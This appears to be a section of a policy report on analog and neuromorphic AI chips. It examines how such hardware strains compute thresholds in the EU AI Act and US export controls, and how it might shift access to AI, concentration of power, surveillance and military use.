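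The 22 kilowatts also covers only the chips. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so the digital run needs about 4.1 megawatts. If the new chips used 100 times less energy but the rest of each server stayed the same, the total would fall only to about 1.9 megawatts. More efficient chips would need less cooling and perhaps fewer servers, so the total could be well below that. Still, a developer would have to make the whole system 100 times as efficient to reach a total of about 41 kilowatts, including the 22 for the chips.

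The number of chips could also reveal the developer. HERMES performs 16.1 trillion operations per second in its accurate mode. Even if it could train models and ran continuously at that speed, the same training run would need about 80,000 chips. They would draw only half a megawatt, but someone would have to manufacture and deliver them.

As of October 2026, no analog or neuromorphic system is known to have trained a model at close to this scale. The Loihi 2 language model ran on that chip but was not trained on it, and training on physical analog arrays has been limited to small tasks. Ordinary progress in digital hardware could cause the same problem more slowly. At the 40% annual improvement that Epoch AI estimates, efficiency rises 100-fold in about 14 years.

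Frontier developers would probably use better hardware to train larger models. The same 2.25 megawatts would then be enough for $10^{27}$ operations. Sastry and colleagues argue similarly that any gain in efficiency makes a given level of capability easier to reach unnoticed, but that the most capable models still come from a few developers with very large facilities, as long as more computation keeps improving models. Efficient hardware therefore does more to weaken a rule meant to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability than a rule aimed at the leading developers.

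### How the EU would count the operations

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers, a digital format with a fixed number of digits and an exponent, so the definition doesn't seem to cover operations on voltages in an analog chip.

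In the earlier example of a spiking layer, 20 additions replaced 1,000 multiply-accumulates, which count as 2,000 operations. If those additions use whole numbers, the chip does no floating-point operations at all. A training run made up of such layers could come to $10^{25}$ operations if we count the multiply-accumulates that were replaced, $10^{23}$ if we count the additions, and zero under a literal reading of the Act.

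Digital chips that train with integers raise the same problem. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues count "operations" of any kind, and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, counts both integer and floating-point operations towards its threshold of $10^{26}$. That wording covers digital spiking chips but doesn't specify how to count an analog chip's operations.

Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds don't work for neuromorphic systems. They are right about the automatic trigger, but the threshold in the EU AI Act only creates a presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, judged by criteria including its number of weights, benchmark results, users, and the estimated cost or energy of its training. The Act also lets the Commission adjust the threshold as hardware becomes more efficient.

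However, the Commission would first have to learn that the model exists, and a developer whose training run doesn't count as floating-point computation could argue that it had nothing to report. This gap is mostly theoretical for now, because developers train nearly all spiking language models on GPUs.

### How US export rules treat analog chips

US export controls once covered analog AI chips explicitly. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 3A090 for advanced AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and required a licence to export them to China. One clause covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units, and examples in the notes included memristors (a kind of resistive memory), photonics, analog memory and spiking units.

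For an analog chip, the exporter multiplied its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by 8, as if every operation used 8 bits. The chip needed a licence if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The exporter had to use the highest possible speed with all units working at once, so inactive neurons did not lower a spiking chip's result.

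The notes also gave a formula in which a unit with $N$ inputs performs $2N-1$ operations per update, with each adjustable weight counted as an input. A p-bit on Extropic's Z1 has 16 neighbours and 16 weights, so $N$ is 32 and each update counts as 63 operations. The usual convention of two operations per multiply-accumulate gives 32.

| Chip | Peak TOPS | Multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
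| HERMES, fast mode | 63 | 8 | 505 |
| EnCharge EN100 | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Z1, usual count | 431 | 8 | 3,450 |
| Z1, formula in the 2022 notes | 849 | 8 | 6,790 |
| H100 | 990 | 16 | 15,840 |

If regulators had treated p-bits as analog units, whether Z1 fell above or below the 4,800 line would have depended on which count they used. By the higher count, Z1, which draws less than 1 watt and holds about 530,000 weights, would get 43% of an H100's score. That comparison is a poor guide to which chip is more useful for building powerful AI.

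Companies objected that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations", and the bureau agreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the four original clauses, including the analog one, with simpler text. The new text covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" that score at least 4,800, or somewhat less if their performance is high for their area. The most natural reading is that a purely analog chip falls outside this entry and that a mixed-signal chip counts only for its digital part. In January 2025 the bureau revised the main paragraph again and added a note to it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so exporters need to check the current wording.

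Several other entries on the US control list cover unconventional hardware. Entry 3A001.a.9 is for neural-network integrated circuits, and 4A004 covers "neural computers" and "optical computers". The 2023 text defines a neural computer as a device that imitates neurons and can change, in hardware, the weights and numbers of its connections based on previous data. Loihi 2 might qualify, since it can learn on the chip, but HERMES and NorthPole probably don't, because their weights are loaded from a file. A nanowire network fits the definition unusually well, since its connections form and break as it runs.

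The definition of an optical computer requires logic elements made of directly coupled optical devices, so a chip that multiplies with light but converts the results to electronic signals after every layer may not qualify.

A broader entry, 3A991, covers chips that reach 8 TOPS and lists in-memory and neural processors as examples. HERMES and the EN100 are fast enough to be covered. But this entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which apply to far fewer countries than the controls on advanced AI chips do.

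Removing the analog clause has probably changed little so far, because HERMES and the EN100 score far below 4,800 under either rule. The gap would matter if a company built an analog chip with more than 600 TOPS and fast links to other chips. The bureau could then restore the clause, ideally with a clearer way of counting.

A limit on each chip also misses systems built from many small chips. The bureau added its measure of performance per area in 2023 because buyers could otherwise combine smaller data-centre chips to match a restricted one. Analog chips that each hold a few million weights pose an extreme version of the same problem, although linking thousands of them takes a lot of extra hardware.

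### Two US rules that no longer apply

Kashif and colleagues also treat two other US measures as current. The first is a 2023 executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

The other measure is the AI diffusion rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025. It would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The difficulty of counting spikes therefore still applies to the EU threshold and state laws, but no longer to these two federal measures.

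### Measuring energy or capability

Kashif and colleagues propose that makers of small AI chips publish the energy each chip uses to produce one output on a standard test. This would help a regulator estimate how much AI a building can run from its power supply. If a chip uses 0.1 joules per token, for example, a 22-kilowatt facility can generate about 220,000 tokens per second. But the energy figure measures efficiency, so a low number doesn't mean the model is weak or safe.

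Regulators could set a threshold for total training energy instead. To cover the efficient run in the example, the threshold would have to be about 49 megawatt-hours. That would also cover an H100 run of $10^{23}$ operations, one-hundredth as many as the efficient run. Each type of hardware would therefore need its own threshold, which regulators would have to lower whenever that hardware became more energy-efficient.

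Another option is to count the operations that a digital computer would need to run the same network. This works well for a crossbar, since the size of a layer determines its number of multiply-accumulates. It also works for Unconventional AI's oscillator model, which the company has so far only simulated on digital hardware. It would fail for a nanowire network, because nobody has a description of one complete enough to simulate.

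Capability tests don't require counting. If a model can help someone design a pathogen or break into a network, it makes no difference whether it runs on light or on transistors. But a regulator can test a model only after someone has trained it, and only if the regulator knows it exists. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules that apply only at deployment come too late for the worst risks, because by then a thief could have taken the weights or the developer could be using the model internally.

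Capability tests are still the best way to deal with unusual hardware, because they can also detect dangerous skills in small models. The revoked executive order set a threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold, because computation is a poor guide to risk for specialised models.

### Reporting built into the chip

Regulators could also track chips and control how they are used. The Cambridge summary describes a global registry in which makers and sellers record every transfer, with a unique identifier on each chip. It also mentions limits on how many other chips each chip can connect to, a way to disable chips remotely, and a switch that starts risky training runs only if several parties consent. It warns that a registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

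A mixed-signal chip could include most of these features. A designer could add a digital counter to a chip like HERMES to record how often its arrays run. TetraMem's MLX300 is meant to include a digital processor that could sign such a record cryptographically. Georgia Tech's FPAA has a microprocessor, but the user controls its software and could turn the reporting off.

POLYN's voice chip has no clock or converters, so it has no digital activity to count, and adding a reporting circuit could use much of the energy that the design saves. Such a chip runs one small fixed network and poses little risk. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of compute governance, mainly to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users.

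Limits on connections between chips might work better for analog chips than for GPUs. A model with 7 billion weights fits on one H100 but would need nearly 1,700 chips like HERMES. If each chip could connect to only a few dozen others in a closed group, no group could hold a large model. The limit would become less effective as analog memory gets denser.

Device variation could help with the registry, because the record of a chip's individual errors that can reveal tampering could also identify the chip. This record is harder to forge than a serial number.

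All these mechanisms need the chipmaker to cooperate, and some carry risks. For example, Sastry and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit a remote off switch. Kashif and colleagues suggest building audit logs and energy limits into neuromorphic hardware from the start. This is easier now, while a few small companies are still choosing their designs, than after millions of chips are in use.

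### Restricting research on new hardware

A treaty could go further and restrict the research itself. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would cap the size of training runs and restrict certain AI research. The argument for including new hardware in such a ban is that if countries agreed to limit training by monitoring GPUs, a new kind of chip that trained large models cheaply could make the agreement unenforceable, and the design might be public before inspectors noticed.

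The strongest objection is that such research is hard to detect. A group can study a new memory cell with a few wafers and ordinary laboratory equipment, so inspectors could not rely on the properties that make large data centres governable and would have to monitor scientists and ideas instead. Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms as hard to detect and note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

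A ban would also be difficult to define. The same resistive memory could store photographs, run a hearing aid or train a neural network, and an oscillator array might be a physics experiment. A broad definition would stop work on low-power sensors and medical devices, and researchers could get around a narrow one by describing their work differently.

Countries outside the treaty could carry on, and existing controls may already encourage them to. One commenter on the 2022 export rule expected China to explore every viable way to stay at the frontier of AI, and to come under more pressure to do so as foreign chips pulled ahead. Analog chips that older factories can make are one such way. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying countries chips gives them a reason to build a separate supply chain, over which outside governments would have less influence.

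No analog system trains large models today, so a general ban would restrict research to prevent a problem that may not arise. It would make more sense for a treaty to require developers to report any new hardware that trains a model above a set size, such as 1 billion weights, along with the hardware's speed and power use. Laboratory research could then continue, and inspectors would have some warning before the hardware reached the scale of a frontier training run.

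### Foundries, converters and digital hosts

Sastry and colleagues discuss neuromorphic chips only in a footnote. They write that the chips are mainly useful for running trained models and will probably depend on the silicon supply chain in the short term. Both statements still fit the evidence in 2026. TSMC made TetraMem's first MLX200 chips, and Extropic builds its p-bits from standard transistors.

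These systems also need ordinary digital hardware, such as the FPGA beside Extropic's Z1 chips. Nearly every large model meant for analog hardware is first trained on GPUs, so that training run is as visible as any other.

Converters are not a very good point of control. Entry 3A991 lists analog-to-digital converters with a resolution of 8 to 11 bits only if they deliver more than 200 million readings per second, and a crossbar can use many slower ones instead. In its fast mode, HERMES would need about 7.5 million readings per second from each converter if it had one per column. The converters are also part of the chip, so nobody has to buy them separately.

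Factories are a better point of control. A foundry knows who ordered a design, how many wafers it delivered and whether the process included phase-change or resistive memory. Governments would have to watch older factories as well as the newest ones, and the older ones also make chips for cars and household appliances. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it didn't intend its 2022 controls to affect chips made with older processes in China, so watching those factories would be a substantial change of policy.

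This would leave China's own factories largely out of reach. It also wouldn't help much with already-trained models, because running a single copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. So chips that only run models are likely to weaken control over who uses AI well before any analog chip weakens control over who trains it.

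## Who gets access and who gains power

AI hardware can be decentralised in where models run, who owns the devices, who can make the chips or who can train the models. People often call hardware "decentralised" when it runs models outside a data centre, but it can be decentralised in that way without being decentralised in the others.

### One card in a laptop

EnCharge's EN100, the analog card for laptops, decentralises only the running of models. A user on a train with no internet connection could ask a language model for help, and no AI company would see the question.

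Few people can get EnCharge's chip so far. Peddie reports that the company has named no customers and given no release date. Defence is one of its main markets, and the US Department of Defense and its research agency, DARPA, funded about five years of the university research behind the chip.

If EnCharge sold millions of cards at laptop prices, ownership would spread, but manufacturing and training would stay concentrated. Its chief executive says standard foundries such as TSMC and GlobalFoundries can make the chip's precise components, but few companies can afford a foundry. The card only runs models that are already trained, and a good language model would normally come from a developer with a large GPU cluster.

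Owning a device doesn't guarantee control of it either. The manufacturer could lock the card so that it runs only approved models, as some phone makers do with apps.

### Does efficiency make AI cheaper?

The argument that efficient local hardware disperses power has three steps: the hardware lowers the cost of AI, lower costs give more people access, and wider access makes power less concentrated.

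The savings are smaller than the efficiency figures suggest, because electricity is a small part of the cost of buying and running a data-centre chip. An H100 that draws 700 watts all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, or $610 worth at 10 cents each. Epoch AI puts the price of specialised AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, electricity makes up about 8% of the combined cost. A chip with the same price and output that used a hundredth of the energy would cut that cost by less than 8%. To make AI much cheaper, new chips would also have to cost less to buy or do more computation.

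Efficiency matters more where electricity is scarce. Naveen Rao, the chief executive of Unconventional AI, told a conference in April 2026 that raising power generation by 10 to 20% takes 20 years (최, 2026, *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 '언컨벤셔널 AI'*). Efficient chips could let a data centre do much more with a fixed grid connection, but this helps the companies that already have connections. Velaura AI, a start-up that claims its chips cut AI power use by a factor of two to four, is negotiating with three of the four largest cloud companies (Dina, 2026, *Velaura AI raises $110mn for low-power AI chips*).

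AI is also getting cheaper without analog hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run benchmarks, found that hardware, algorithms and market forces together cut the price of achieving a given score five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a one-off tenfold saving from analog chips would equal 12 to 17 months of these price cuts.

### What digital devices show

No analog chip has yet brought language models to large numbers of people, so the evidence that cheaper hardware widens access comes from digital laptops and open-weight models, and applies to analog chips only by analogy.

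*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models that can run on local hardware, using about a million single questions. For 88.7% of the questions, at least one model gave a satisfactory answer. For ordinary chat, "satisfactory" meant at least as good as an answer from an open model with 235 billion weights.

However, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. The best single model averaged 71.4% across the four sets of questions, and it needs a high-end computer with about 128 gigabytes of memory. A model with 4 billion weights averaged 49.6%. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and answered single questions, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work on a task for hours.

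Even so, the share of questions that local models could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

A single user doesn't need a data-centre chip to run a large model fast enough. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates that an Apple M4 Max can run a model with 70 billion weights at 10 to 11 tokens per second. An H100 would reach about 90, but would cost 20 times as much and draw 40 times the power. The Apple chip would use about a fifth as much energy per token. The paper concludes that consumer hardware can serve 70 to 80% of companies' AI workloads, but these figures show only that the hardware is fast enough and don't measure the quality of the answers.

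Data centres regain the advantage by batching requests. In the measurements described earlier, an H100 handling 64 requests at once used 0.091 joules per token and generated about 3,200 tokens per second. An EN100, limited to about 10 tokens per second with a model of similar size, would use 0.8 joules per token at its rated power, about nine times as much. The EN100 may draw less power while it waits for memory, and the H100 figure excludes the rest of the server. Matching the output of one H100 would also take about 320 EN100s.

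Local hardware could give many people a useful assistant, but anyone who wants to run thousands of agents at once would do better with a data centre. The assistant also depends on someone publishing its weights. If the leading developers stopped publishing theirs, owners of local hardware would rely on older models or on whatever smaller developers could train.

### A tenfold gain for everyone

The last step, from wider access to less concentration, is the weakest. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that cheaper computation lets more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and also gives everyone, including the richest developers, better performance for the same money (the performance effect). The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which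 applied it to training data.

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance $p$ as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent on computation, $f_h$ converts money into operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Both contributed when the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

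Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on a training run, a small group spends $100,000, and a dollar buys $10^{17}$ operations. Now suppose both can buy new hardware that performs ten times as many operations per dollar.

| | Laboratory | Small group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{22}$ operations | 10,000 to 1 |
| After | $10^{27}$ operations | $10^{23}$ operations | 10,000 to 1 |

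The access effect is that the small group can now train a model that is useful for hacking, if such a model needs $10^{23}$ operations. The performance effect is that the laboratory can train a model with ten times as much computation as before and may discover new abilities that nobody else can afford, even though the gap in compute between the two is unchanged.

Better hardware would also leave less time to prepare for dangerous abilities. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) estimates that progress doubles the effective compute a given budget can buy about every eight months. At that rate, the small group would need about nine years to match the laboratory's original run. A tenfold improvement in hardware would shorten that by more than two years.

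Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use this time to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in biology, where even a better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

Their simple model also assumes that everyone gets the new hardware at the same time and that budgets stay constant. In practice, large developers keep raising their budgets and sometimes design their own chips, which gives them cheaper and earlier access.

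### When small developers catch up

A constant gap in compute doesn't have to mean a constant gap in usefulness. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will nearly catch up, because each further increase in compute improves a model less. They measure this with training loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as

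$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is effective compute, which includes better algorithms, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Halving this loss takes about 90 times as much compute, which makes $\alpha$ roughly 0.15.

Suppose two developers start with the same budget and a removable loss of 1. One keeps its budget fixed, and the other multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year, the rate in the MIT brief. Both benefit from the eight-month doubling.

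| Year | Fixed budget | Growing budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.04 | Below 0.001 | 0.04 |

After ten years, the richer developer uses over 300,000 times as much compute, yet the difference in loss is already shrinking.

Whether this matters depends on what people want from a model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, compares two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and cares only about how often it is right. No model can be right more than 100% of the time, so the cheap model eventually becomes almost as good as the expensive one. The other engineer wants the AI to complete ever longer tasks without help.

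In year ten of the example, the cheap model's removable loss is about seven times the expensive one's, and so is its error rate when both rates are small. If the cheap model makes a mistake on 2% of steps, the expensive one does so on about 0.28%. The cheap model would then have an even chance of finishing a 34-step task without a mistake, and the expensive one would have the same chance on a task of about 250 steps. A difference of less than two percentage points in accuracy per step therefore lets the expensive model do tasks about seven times as long with the same chance of success.

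Fogelson and colleagues prove that any measure with an upper limit eventually converges in this way. A measure without a limit converges only if it grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, assuming it grows smoothly enough. The length of tasks an AI can complete doesn't meet that condition, so richer developers could keep a lead in task length.

Pilz and colleagues describe two other ways for leaders to keep power after rivals catch up technically. A company can build its model into products that people already use, so that switching is inconvenient. In direct contests such as financial trading, whoever has a slightly better model can take most of the profit.

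Ownership of digital chips has become more concentrated as the chips have become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Efficiency may not have caused this concentration, but it wasn't enough to prevent it. Owning chips is also different from training the best models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute, though their share may grow.

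### Making chips in older factories

The ability to make useful AI chips is a different kind of power. Analog chips could spread it to more countries because they don't need the newest factories. Working analog chips range from HERMES, made at 14 nanometres, to Georgia Tech's FPAA, made at 350.

A country cut off from advanced manufacturing could use such chips to run open-weight models that others have trained, but it would need a lot of them. A model with 7 billion weights would need nearly 1,700 chips the size of HERMES. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 430, so the model would take about four wafers even if every chip worked. Denser memory would reduce the number of chips, but a factory would have to learn to make resistive or phase-change cells as well as ordinary transistors.

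Such a country could also use digital chips. About 19 of IBM's 12-nanometre NorthPole chips could hold the same model's weights at 4 bits per weight. An older process also makes the digital parts of an analog chip less efficient, including the circuits that handle attention. For now, the most realistic products from an older factory are sensors and chips that run small models for robots or drones. The country would still need GPUs to train large models.

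Nanowire networks assemble themselves, so making one may not require a cleanroom or the precise optical equipment that ordinary chips need. Rager and Webster suggest that someone could eventually sell benchtop kits for making them, first to researchers and later to hobbyists. They worry that this would speed up development, let individuals take risks on their own and make monitoring much harder. They compare these risks to existing concerns about biosafety and 3D-printed weapons.

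But a hobbyist would also need electrodes, circuits to read the signals, and a digital computer to train each network separately. These networks can't yet do anything like writing text, so home-made ones are unlikely to spread advanced AI soon.

### What it takes to build a new kind of chip

Unconventional AI shows how much money and expertise a serious attempt at new hardware can take. It raised $475 million within about three months of its founding, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Co-founder Rao had sold a chip company to Intel and an AI company to Databricks. According to 최, his co-founders are professors at MIT and Stanford and an analog circuit designer who had worked at Google, Qualcomm and Intel. The investors include two of Silicon Valley's best-known venture firms and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

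That still wasn't enough to turn its research into a product. In October 2026, the company agreed to buy NeuReality, an Israeli chip start-up, for its experienced engineers. Nellis reports that Unconventional AI had expected to need five years to develop a product, but that AI tools had sped up the work. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel’s NeuReality* cites market estimates that put the price at $150 million to $200 million. About 40 people will join, which works out to roughly $4 million to $5 million per person, though the price also includes NeuReality's technology.

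A start-up can design advanced hardware and still become part of a richer company, as NeuReality did. It had raised $105 million and developed several chips, and investors had valued it at $220 million in 2023.

Conventional data centres attract far more money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they spend $475 million about every five hours. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, not all of it on AI.

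Labs that rent computing power also need enormous budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Even the largest companies are under some financial strain. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relays a Financial Times report that Google, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash in the quarter than their businesses brought in. This gives them a strong reason to buy more efficient chips or the companies that make them.

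A company with a much better chip could still weaken Nvidia by selling to everyone, and could become powerful itself, as Nvidia did. But if that company controlled the only good design, the market would be no less concentrated than it is now.

### Running a model without a provider

Running a model on one's own device has clear benefits. A doctor could dictate notes without sending them to an AI company. A farmer or a rescue team could use the model without a network connection. A business wouldn't lose access if its provider went bankrupt, raised its prices or stopped serving its country.

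The same independence removes some safeguards. A provider that hosts a model can notice that a customer is sending many requests about breaking into power stations, and close the account. If the model runs on the customer's own computer, the developer cannot see those requests. Open-weight models are the closest analogy. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers who publish a model's weights permanently give up the ability to moderate its use, which they would keep if the model stayed on their own servers.

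Models on private devices are also harder to update. A provider can fix a dangerous flaw in a hosted model for every user at once. If the model is on a million devices and 90% of owners install the fix, the flaw remains on 100,000. Chips with weights fixed at manufacture would have to be recalled.

Manufacturers could keep some control by requiring devices to check for updates or refuse unapproved models. But this would reduce the independence that makes local operation attractive, and a government could use the same controls to censor what people ask.

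Efficient chips may have their largest effect in surveillance. Innatera's Pulsar, a spiking chip for sensors, can recognise a person from radar signals, partly by movements as small as a heartbeat. *Innatera’s Pulsar Delivers Brain-Inspired Computing to Power-Constrained Edge AI Devices* (Cox, 2026) reports the company's claim that this extends a video doorbell's battery life from 3 to 18 months, because the camera stays off until someone approaches. Recording less video is better for privacy, but a landlord could hide a similar sensor in a flat and leave it there for months.

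Local processing also makes mass surveillance cheaper. Suppose a city has a million cameras that each send 2 megabits of video per second. If a chip in each camera instead recognised faces and sent only a 100-byte record of each person, and 1,000 people passed each camera every day, the cameras would send a total of 100 gigabytes a day, which is less than the video feeds produce in half a second. The footage would stay on the cameras, but the government would have a searchable record of where people went.

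Weapons raise a similar problem. Peddie reports that EnCharge works with the US military and its contractors on autonomous systems with limited battery power and network access. *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that makes low-power AI chips for robots, drones and cars. A drone that can recognise objects on board doesn't need a radio link that an enemy could jam, though neither source describes a weapon that selects its own targets.

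The energy saved might be modest. If a small drone uses 150 watts to fly and its computer uses 40 (illustrative figures), replacing the computer with an 8-watt chip would let it fly about 20% longer. Lower weight and cost could matter more, because they would let an army or an armed group deploy many more drones. These drones might also need less human control, which would make it easier to carry out attacks without a person approving each target.

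### Who would benefit from better chips

The effect on power would depend on who could buy the new chips and what they could do with them.

| | Sold to everyone | Kept by a few laboratories | Confined to sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains access | Anyone with a chip and an open-weight model | Customers, on the laboratories' terms | Owners of devices |
| Who gains most power | Probably the largest buyers | The laboratories | Organisations with many devices |
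| Main danger | Misuse that no provider can monitor | A growing lead that outsiders can't check | Cheap surveillance and weapons |
| Digital analogy | Laptops running open-weight models | Google's own AI chips | Low-power chips for cameras and drones |

If companies sold efficient chips to everyone, ordinary users would gain a lot. But the AI laboratories would buy the same chips and could outbid others while supply was short. Open weights would matter as much as cheap hardware, because without them people would still depend on a provider to use AI.

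A few laboratories could gain much more if they kept the hardware to themselves. If a laboratory with 10,000 times as much compute as a small group made its own chips 100 times better, its advantage would grow to a million to one. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that its own chips provide three-quarters of that. Google is only a partial example, since it also rents its chips to customers. A design could also be hard to keep secret, since engineers change jobs and rivals often find similar solutions.

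Current products fit the sensor scenario best. Pulsar handles narrow tasks, as do POLYN's voice and tyre chips, and no analog chip on sale is known to run a large language model better than digital hardware. This scenario would hardly change the balance of power between AI laboratories. It would most affect the people the sensors monitor, such as tenants, workers and protesters, who often don't own the devices.
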